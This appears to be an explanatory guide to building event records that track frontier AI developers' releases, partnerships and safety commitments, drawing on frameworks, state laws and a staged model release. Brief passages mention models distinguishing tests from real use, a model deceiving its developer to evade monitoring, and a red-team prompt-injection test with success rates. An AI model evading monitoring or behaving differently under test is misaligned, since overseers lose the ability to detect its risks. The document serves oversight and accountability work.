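# Monitoring frontier AI developers for early warning through their releases, partnerships and safety commitments

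## What is tracked, and what would count as a warning

Monitoring frontier AI developers means keeping a dated record of the public actions of companies that train the most capable AI models, and using it to judge whether the risk of a catastrophe has changed. Charities, researchers, journalists and some governments do this from outside the companies. They can see when a company releases a model, signs an agreement with another organisation, or makes, changes or drops a promise about safety. They cannot see models that a company has trained but not announced, and they seldom see its contracts.

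Monitoring developers' public conduct is worth trying because better evidence tends to come late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench a useless measure if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Keeping a public record takes few resources and might shorten the wait, but it helps only if developers' public conduct changes before the harm occurs, which isn't guaranteed.

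### Developers, frameworks, system cards and internal deployment

A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, which are among the most capable of their time. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Usually, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for that capability, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it.

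Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), for example, a model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, where the model opens a new route to severe harm, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. All twelve policies cover safeguards on deployment, nine contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

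A system card is a developer's report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It provides evidence about that model, which the framework, as a general promise, does not, but the developer writes both. The evidence has also become weaker, because Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

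Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model that outsiders cannot access. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments long before any customer sees it. Outsiders have seen little of this use. One exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. METR looked for misalignment risks, which arise when an AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

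### What the Seoul signatories promised

Most current safety frameworks stem at least partly from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the 16, along with Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

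The full text, of which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy, has eight numbered commitments. The first five concern the risks themselves. Signatories agreed to:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I)
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II)
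- explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III)
- state what they will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it at all (IV)
- keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

Commitment VI adds internal roles and resources. Under VII, the signatories publish how they are carrying out the first six, and under VIII they explain whether and how governments, academics and other outsiders help assess the risks.

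Under the Seoul commitments, a signatory may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In practice, the company itself judges whether this is the case. Signatories may also change their approach over time, but they promised to disclose changes publicly and explain them. A silent revision, meaning a change in a published framework that the developer's own account of the revision omits, can therefore break the Seoul promise even if the new wording is harmless.

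The commitments are voluntary, and compliance has been patchy. Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the resulting twenty have published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because each published something related but narrower. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and still calls on Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's current name) to publish a framework.

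New legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the twelve frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Where such a law applies, a developer that edits its framework may also be changing its legal duties.

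### Why these events might matter, and why they might not

A public event can contribute to catastrophic risk or be a sign of it. A release contributes to the risk if it gives the public a dangerous capability, and is a sign if it only reveals how capable the company's models had already become. Either could be useful for early warning, but a sign that appears after the danger has begun gives no lead time (the time between a warning and the outcome it warns of).

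**Releases.** Releases are worth logging because they put a model within reach of people who might misuse it, and a developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot take them back. But a release can follow months of internal use, so without earlier disclosure its date shows only the latest time by which a capability existed. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that until recently governments and the public first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. He proposes that developers disclose some facts before training starts, including the expected dates, computing power, kind of data and capability level. Companies may regard much of this as commercially sensitive. Belfield answers that they already have the information, so disclosing it takes little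 work, and that they can give the sensitive parts to governments alone.

A record confined to releases can miss a developer's most capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7. Sempere (2026), in a weekly bulletin on global risks, noted that it was less capable than Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release.

**Partnerships.** An agreement with a cloud provider, an investor, a government or an outside evaluator can change how much computing power a developer has, who uses its models and for what, and who may inspect them. The agreements behind METR's pilot added oversight by giving an outside body a view of internal deployment. A defence contract might reduce oversight if secrecy rules prevented outside scrutiny of the model's use, though a military customer could also insist on stricter security than the developer had before. The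 Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from earlier bans on military applications and began to seek defence partnerships, and its reviewers flagged this as an emerging harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that this is the panel's assessment of a policy shift, and that military use alone is no evidence that a model is unsafe. A count of partnerships is close to useless because an agreement's effect on risk depends on its terms, which the parties often keep confidential.

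**Commitments.** A promise to pause under stated conditions constrains a company when it has the most to lose by pausing. Removing the promise makes it easier for the company to continue with inadequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

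A company can reword a promise without changing anything it does. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Five of them date from 2026, so an observer who treated every new version as a warning would have raised the alarm five times that year. Sometimes practice slips while the text stays the same, which is probably worse. The Future of Life Institute, pointing to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice.

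One reason to record promises still is that dropping one may carry more information than making one. Promises are easy to make and good for a company's reputation, but withdrawing one in public does the company some harm, which it has little reason to accept unless it expects the promise to constrain it. This argument rests on incentives, and it would fail wherever a company loosens its text only to tidy it up. It also applies better to firm commitments than to statements of intent. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked developers' safety practices, asked companies to distinguish between explaining their plans and making binding commitments, and a record of promises needs the same distinction.

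### Scorecards, event records and watch services

Most existing trackers are scorecards, which periodically grade developers against a rubric. For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence that the Institute had gathered under 37 headings. The index shows how the companies compared at one date, but much less about what changed and when. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but a company's rank can change because other companies' grades changed, or because the reviewers, who choose their own weights, came to see the same conduct differently. Even the people who make scorecards can be uneasy about the figures. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the owner of AI Lab Watch wrote that he saw his rebuilt version mostly as "a collection of information".

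An event record is a dataset in which each row describes one event, meaning a change in a developer's public conduct. Every row gives the date, the developer, the source and what changed, but no grade. After an incident, an investigator can use the record to check what outsiders could have known the week before.

A watch service monitors news and issues alerts. Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate large-scale catastrophes of every kind, uses software to sift news items and has forecasters assign probabilities to developments that seem important. Watch services and scorecards both depend on information about events, so a good event record could support both.

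The table covers the main examples. SaferAI says it rates companies' risk management practices (beSpacific, *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*). Researchers at Stanford University score how much developers disclose about their models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether the signatories had kept their Seoul promises.

| Tracker | Owner | Object | Latest known status |
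|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Scorecard of developers' safety practices, with a separate page of commitments | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Scorecard of nine developers | Active; edition of July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Scorecard of risk management; twelve frameworks on 65 criteria | Framework study revised in March 2026 |
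| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford University researchers | Scorecard of what developers disclose | 2025 edition; no 2026 edition confirmed |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Scorecard of follow-through on the Seoul commitments | Report of February 2025; later upkeep unconfirmed |
| Published company policies | METR | Archive of safety frameworks and their versions | Active in 2026 |
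| Global Risks Watch | Sentinel | Watch service for catastrophic risks of all kinds | Weekly in April 2026; later status unconfirmed |

None of the seven is an event record for releases, partnerships and commitments together. METR's archive comes nearest, for frameworks alone.

The last column matters because trackers of this kind depend on a few people and can lapse without notice. Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped, but the newsletter directory Reletter still labeled *AI Lab Watch* "Active" and "Weekly" nine months after its last issue. Anyone who relies on a tracker should check that it is still maintained before taking a lack of updates to mean that nothing has happened.

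### From an indicator to a warning

An indicator is something defined in advance whose appearance would suggest that risk has changed. An indication is documented evidence that the indicator has appeared. (The Future of Life Institute also calls its 37 grading headings "indicators", which is a different use of the word.)

Suppose an observer had written down this indicator in January 2026: a developer weakens a promise to pause when its safeguards fall short. In February Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Future of Life Institute describes as a "walk-back on pause commitments". The dated old and new texts would together be the indication. It matters that the indicator was written down beforehand, because the record holds so many events that after a disaster anyone can find one that looks like a warning.

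Unlike an indication, a warning needs a stated outcome, a time window and a probability. In Sempere's bulletin of 20 April 2026, for example, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or cyber campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 25%. The forecasters based the figure on that month's concern over Mythos "and other developments" but didn't say how much each had affected their estimates, so the step from event to probability remains a matter of judgement.

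No later event could prove the sentence "the risk of a serious cyberattack is rising" wrong, because it doesn't specify how serious an attack, by when, or from what level the risk is rising. The 14% forecast can be checked, though not by one quiet year, since a 14% chance means nothing happens about six times in seven. If forecasts like this are accurate, roughly one in seven should come true over a large number of them. It also helps to agree beforehand whose damage estimate will count, because estimates of the cost of cyberattacks vary widely.

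A risk can be called "rising" if the same forecasters answer the same question some months later and give a higher figure for a window of the same length. A 14% chance of losing at least $15 billion over the year is an expected loss of at least $2.1 billion, which a bank supervisor or an insurer can compare with the price of precautions when deciding what to do.

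## Writing the rules for the record: developers, sources and event fields

An event record is useful only if two people who read the same announcement would enter it in roughly the same way. To make that likely, the record's owner writes a codebook, a set of rules for what counts as an event and how to fill in each field. A coder is a person or program that applies the codebook to a source. It's best to write the rules before collecting much data, because a rule written after a dramatic event tends to fit that event too closely.

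### Which developers to include

An event record limited to companies that have signed a pledge would leave out those that have promised least, and a developer could avoid attention by refusing to sign. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, assessing only companies that had joined the Seoul commitments and then published a framework. Its twelve companies include Cohere, Naver and Magic but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had neither signed nor published. That rule makes sense for a study of frameworks, since a company without one has nothing to grade.

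A computing threshold applies to companies regardless of what they have promised. California's Senate Bill 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures.

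Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. California's legislators seem to have seen this problem, since they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to consider whether anyone but the developer can verify who is covered. A compute rule also misses a company that reaches a dangerous capability with less computing power, and the revenue test misses one that has raised billions but sold little.

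Ranking developers by model capability fits the record's purpose most closely. But outsiders can only rank models they can test, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself would rank too low. Developers would also drop in and out of the record as their rivals released new models, which would leave gaps in their histories. A fixed list, like the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, avoids those gaps and keeps one year comparable with the next, but it goes out of date when a newcomer catches up.

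The best choice is probably a fixed list of companies that the owner reviews every six months. A company joins if it has signed a pledge, if a credible estimate puts one of its models above 10²⁶ operations, or if it has a model near the top of a ranking named in the codebook. It stays for at least two years after it last met any of these tests, since a company that has fallen behind may be training its next model. When a company joins, coders should also fill in its previous year, so that it doesn't appear to have done nothing before it was added.

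From 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with the state. These will be the first official lists to check against, but they will omit companies below the revenue threshold and any that fail to file.

### Which sources count, and in what order

A company's own document is the best evidence of what it promised and poor evidence of whether it kept the promise. The codebook should therefore let the order of sources vary by field. For the basic facts of an event, this default order works reasonably well:

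1. filings with regulators and courts
2. the developer's own documents, such as its framework, system cards and announcements
3. statements by governments, including their testing institutes
4. established news organisations
5. leaks and anonymous claims.

Filings come first because a company that lies in one usually faces a penalty. All three state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has narrowed the gap between filings and blog posts. However, the laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

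News reports matter most for events that neither the company nor a government wants to announce. Five outlets that repeat one agency story count as one source. The coder also records leaks, with the status "unconfirmed", because otherwise the record would contain only what companies and officials chose to reveal. If the company later confirms a leak, the coder changes the status and keeps the date the leak first appeared.

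Coders can use commentary by lawyers and analysts to find events but shouldn't rely on it for the details. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) states that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. A more serious discrepancy concerns the date New York's act takes effect. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, but the codified act, in the New York State Senate's revision of 3 April 2026, gives 1 January 2027. A coder who relied on the commentary would expect the first New York documents six months too late.

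### What the law makes public

Much of what a monitor can collect now depends on four laws. California's governor signed that state's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the duties it imposes. New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers have until 2028 to comply with the audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework.

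| Law | In force | Goes to the public | Goes only to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework; material changes with reasons, within 30 days; transparency report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed with the state | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use |
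| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report and a list of filers | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Under the Code of Practice, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents |

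The transparency report is the most useful of these documents for an event record. It must appear before or with the model, and it contains the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Illinois also wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help people who use software to code events.

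None of this applies to a model that stays inside the company. In all three states "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. Developers report risks from internal use to the state in confidential summaries. The public cannot obtain these summaries or incident reports through freedom-of-information requests. It gets an annual report with anonymised totals, from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A monitor cannot use these totals to write an entry for a particular developer.

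The states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it under these laws.

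In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider system, though one that still excludes the general public. Developers would report details of training runs only to governments, but would also share risk assessments, incidents and near misses with independent experts and with other developers that contribute information of their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these two kinds of information overlap, since a technique for making a model safer can also reveal how the company trained it.

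In Europe, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" can show compliance with the AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues note. The Code specifies what these frameworks must contain more exactly than California's law does. California requires a developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, whereas the Code, as quoted by METR, requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. An unreached tier would make a good indicator for an outside observer, but the company may publish only a summary of the document that defines it.

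Developers may now keep more than one framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the older document because it was more comprehensive. An event record needs to track both, since a company could weaken a voluntary promise without changing the document it relies on for legal compliance.

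### What counts as one event

Each event is one action by one developer on one object, such as a model, an agreement or a framework. Coders still need rules for cases where announcements and events don't match one to one.

- **Split** an announcement if it contains actions that the developer could reverse separately. A company that releases a model and revises its framework on the same morning has produced two events.
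- **Merge** reports of the same action, and treat a document that merely accompanies an action as part of it. A system card published with its model belongs to the release.
- **Link** the stages of a longer process. A planned release, a limited release and a cancellation are three events with a shared thread number.
- **Correct** an entry by adding a new version of it, with the date and the reason, and keep the old one. A later investigator needs to see the mistakes as well.

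The last rule applies only to errors by the coder. If a company announces a release for October and then cancels it, the original entry was correct, and the cancellation is a new event.

Splitting entries by topic instead of by action can lead people to count the same action more than once. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government policy, files the Illinois legislature's vote of 29 May 2026 as a testing requirement in *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), as cybersecurity regulation in *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315* (2026), and as an organisational requirement in *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315* (2026). Separate entries suit a reader who wants to follow only cybersecurity rules, but a count of adopted measures would include this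 vote at least three times. It is safer to enter each action once and attach as many topic labels as it needs.

When sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments, each made a promise it could later break alone, so the record needs sixteen rows for this joint action. A shared group number lets an analyst count them as one agreement. The codebook also needs a rule for model versions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) treats Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as separate units, and the codebook has to state whether it does the same.

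### Three dates for every event

Each event needs the date it happened, the date someone announced it, and the date the coder found it. The gap between the first two shows how long outsiders did not know about the event, and the gap between the last two shows how long the monitor took to find it.

Confusing the date of an event with the date a coder found it can overstate how much warning the method gives. Suppose a developer changes its framework on 3 March and publishes the change on 27 March, within California's 30-day limit, and a coder finds it on 30 March. If an incident follows on 10 April, the change came 38 days before it, but the monitor could have given at most 11 days' warning. Any test of lead time has to count from the date the coder found the event.

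Laws have the same problem, but it is more complicated. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, the governor signed it on 19 December and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect in 2027. Any of these could reasonably count as the date New York regulated frontier AI, so the record should give each stage its own entry.

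The earliest date can be wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* dates the introduction of the Illinois act to 24 January 2025. According to the entry, the bill at that time made only technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act. The Senate later replaced the whole text and passed the new version on 21 May 2026. Treating the introduction as the start of the AI proposal could therefore date it well over a year too early. The same error can occur when a developer rewrites a web page but leaves the original date at the top.

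The exact day is often unknown. In that case, the coder should enter the month or a date range and mark how precise the date is, because the next person will mistake a guess at the first of the month for a known date.

### A sample record

The entry below describes the invented framework change from the example above. The third column shows which parts are facts that anyone can check against the source, which are classifications that follow from the codebook, and which are the coder's own judgements.

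| Field | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Event and thread number | E-0412, thread T-0098 | Administrative |
| Developer | Developer A | Fact |
| Type | Safety framework revised | Classification |
| Stage | In force | Classification |
| What changed | Deletes the promise that an outside body will test each model before release | Fact |
| Happened / announced / found | 3 March / 27 March / 30 March 2026, all exact | Fact |
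| Source | Developer's framework page, rank 2 | Fact |
| Archived copy | Old and new versions, saved 30 March 2026 | Fact |
| Coder and codebook version | Coder 03, checked by coder 07; version 1.2 | Administrative |
| Confidence that the entry is accurate | High: both texts are available | Judgement |
| Assumed direction of risk | Up: less outside testing | Judgement |

The last two fields record different things but are easy to confuse. A coder can be certain that a company signed a defence contract without knowing whether it raises or lowers risk. The direction field should therefore allow "unclear" as well as "up", "down" and "none", and should always include a reason. Ideally a second person fills it in after the factual fields are final, because someone who has already decided that a change is dangerous may describe it in stronger words than the text supports.

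An empty field can mean that the developer hasn't disclosed something, that the question doesn't apply, or that the coder never looked. The codebook should have a separate entry for each, because only the first reveals anything about the developer.

The archived copy matters because companies edit and delete pages. AGORA's entry on the Seoul commitments is a good model. It gives the text and its collection date, 22 September 2024, with a warning that the text may have changed since. It also shows that a second editor has not yet checked the summary.

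Coders should also declare their interests. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's assessment. The connection doesn't show that the score was biased, and Stelling and colleagues disclose it, so readers can judge for themselves.

### Lessons from political event data

Political scientists have built event records from news reports for decades and have made most of the common mistakes. They try to make categories exclusive and exhaustive, so that each event fits exactly one.

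CAMEO, a scheme from the early 2000s for coding dealings between governments and other groups, has 20 main categories, from making a public statement to using mass violence. Many of its subcategories combine an action with its subject. For example, demands for economic aid and demands for military aid have separate codes, as do appeals for each. Its successor, PLOVER, cut the main categories to 16 and moved the form and subject of an action into separate fields.

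A record of AI developers should copy PLOVER here and use the type "agreement signed", with separate fields for the other party and the subject. If the types instead included both "government agreement" and "safety agreement", a contract that lets a government institute test a model would fit both. Different coders would choose differently, and the totals for each type would depend on who coded the events.

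ACLED, which records political violence and protest around the world, shows the value of a strict unit. It defines an event by type, actors, place and day, so every coder records a three-day battle as three events. ACLED also has a category called "strategic developments" for events such as peace agreements and arrests that may affect later violence, and it warns users not to compare these across countries and periods as they would other events. A record of developers will also need an "other" category, and if many events end up in it, the codebook is missing a type.

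Without an exhaustive list of categories, coders force events into ones that don't fit. AGORA, whose categories suit legislation, lists the Seoul commitments as proposed by a private company but "not yet enacted". The companies had already agreed to the commitments, and enactment was never going to follow. A user who filtered the database for measures in effect would miss them.

Duplicates can do even more damage. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight charted kidnappings in Nigeria with GDELT, an automated dataset that uses CAMEO's categories. It had to correct the article because it had treated the number of news reports as the number of kidnappings. A record of AI developers would be just as vulnerable to this error, since one release by a famous company can produce hundreds of articles.

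### Version numbers and recoding

The codebook's rules will change, however careful the first version is. Each version needs a number, and each entry needs the number of the version used to code it. Otherwise, readers may mistake a change in the rules for a change in what developers are doing.

Suppose a record lists 40 partnerships for 2026, ten of which are agreements to resell a model. In January 2027 the record's owner decides to stop counting resale agreements. If developers sign the same number and mix of agreements in 2027, the record will show 30 partnerships, a 25% drop caused only by the rule change. To prevent this, coders have to apply the new rule to the 2026 entries as well.

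New York's RAISE Act first defined a large frontier developer by the cost of computing power, and an amendment replaced that with a revenue test. A company could have moved in or out of the category without changing anything it did. A codebook that borrows a legal definition should therefore copy the wording and its date, not just refer to "the definition in the RAISE Act". SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, while its later one used only frameworks, partly because larger companies publish more. Both choices are defensible, but a difference between a company's two scores could come from the new rule as easily as from a change in the company.

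Small clarifications to the rules don't require recoding. Software-style version numbers work well for marking the difference. Going from version 1.2 to 1.3 means a rule is explained better, while going to 2.0 means a change in which events qualify or how coders classify them, which does require recoding. Stelling and colleagues handled new evidence in a similar way. When a company updated its framework during their assessment, they rescored the affected criteria and then reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency.

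A small team may not have time to recode thousands of entries, and may have to recode a random sample instead and publish an estimate of how much the new rule changes the totals. Either way, it should keep the old codes beside the new ones. If the original page is gone and nobody saved a copy, the old code has to stay, with a note that no one can check it.

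## Recording model releases

A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-6 Astra when the company gave it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and most paying customers had to wait longer. Each stage is therefore a separate event in one thread, and the codebook has to state where one stage ends and the next begins.

### Seven stages and how to tell them apart

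| Stage | Test for the coder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's staff or software use the model for work, and no outsider can | Astra as a coding agent inside OpenAI |
| Selected testers | Chosen outsiders can use the model, but only to evaluate it | Apollo Research with Astra |
| Limited preview | Chosen outsiders can use it for their own work | Astra on 3 September 2026 |
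| General availability | Anyone who accepts the published terms and price can use it, without individual approval | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights | Meta's Llama models |
| Withdrawal | People who had access lose it | GPT-5 in OpenAI's programming interface (API) |
| Cancellation | The developer confirms that it will not carry out a planned release | GPT-6.1 Astra |

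A model can skip stages or be at two of them at once. Companies use different names for the stages, so coders should classify a release by what people are allowed to do with the model. For example, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to "alpha testers". If those testers use the functions to find flaws in their own systems, the release counts as a limited preview in the table.

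The record of a model's withdrawal needs to name the channel it was withdrawn from. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would leave the API. OpenAI's definition of a shut-down model covers only requests through the standard API, so the company could still run such a model elsewhere.

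Anyone with an account can easily check a claim that a model is generally available. The web page *OpenAI GPT-6 Beta Access Rollout* (2026) announced that OpenAI had begun offering GPT-6 to customers on 7 March 2026, six months before the first GPT-6 model appeared. Coders should reject a false report like this one rather than record it as an unconfirmed leak.

### What to record beside the date

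Each entry needs the access terms, including customers, channels and price, and a release date with its time zone. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* dates the launch of GPT-6.2 to 18 November, Japanese time, while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Unless the codebook specifies which time zone to use, two careful coders could record dates a day apart.

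**Safeguards for each version.** Two customers can use the same model under different restrictions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of Astra helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but refused to create exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Trusted users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme were to get more access later. The exploit-building scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from the less restricted version, so they show what the model can do, rather than what an ordinary subscriber can get from it.

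Coders should record a model's risk classification in the company's exact words. OpenAI has written that it "cannot rule out" a risk level, that it is "treating" a model as having reached one, and that a model "meets" one. The first two can be precautions, while the third is a finding. A field that holds only "High" or "Critical" would hide this difference.

**System card.** The record should give the card's form and the number of days between its publication and customers' first access to the model. A coder who searches for a document named after the model will sometimes record a card as missing when it exists. For example, OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, in an appendix to Astra's card. Its *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the same card, and it had earlier documented GPT-5.2 in an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

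System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and by the end of the month the card's change log listed revisions on three dates. OpenAI corrected health scores produced by a misconfigured test, removed a chart, and added a caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The public log is good practice, but it doesn't replace an archived copy from launch day.

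The entry should name each outside tester and state what it tested, on which version and for how long. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried to redirect Astra with instructions hidden in web pages and files. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% figure describes the product more than the model alone.

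### GPT-6 Astra, stage by stage

The public history of Astra's release starts four weeks before launch, with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before publishing it, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

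| Date in 2026 | What happened | How to code it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | Provisional classification; announced 7 August |
| By 7 August | Internal work on Astra is under way; OpenAI pauses the parts that fall short of new security rules | Internal activity; start date not disclosed |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold | Final classification |
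| 3 September | A limited set of organisations gets access; OpenAI publishes the system card | Limited preview; card after 0 days |
| "Over the coming days" | Paid ChatGPT plans, the API and Amazon's cloud service | General availability; planned until a source confirms the day |
| After launch | A few testers, then members of Daybreak Blue, get advanced cybersecurity functions | Limited preview of a separate version |

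The second row is the least precise. The "internal activities" on 7 August included training and evaluation, which are part of building a model. The system card mentions a period of restricted deployment before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent, but this shows only that internal deployment began before 3 September. A coder should enter both facts and leave the start date open.

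The August statement gave everyone outside the company 27 days' notice of the first limited preview. That is much better than learning of a model from its launch post, which Belfield describes as the usual practice. The exact launch date stayed secret until late. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that on 1 September OpenAI was still declining to give a time frame for the broad release.

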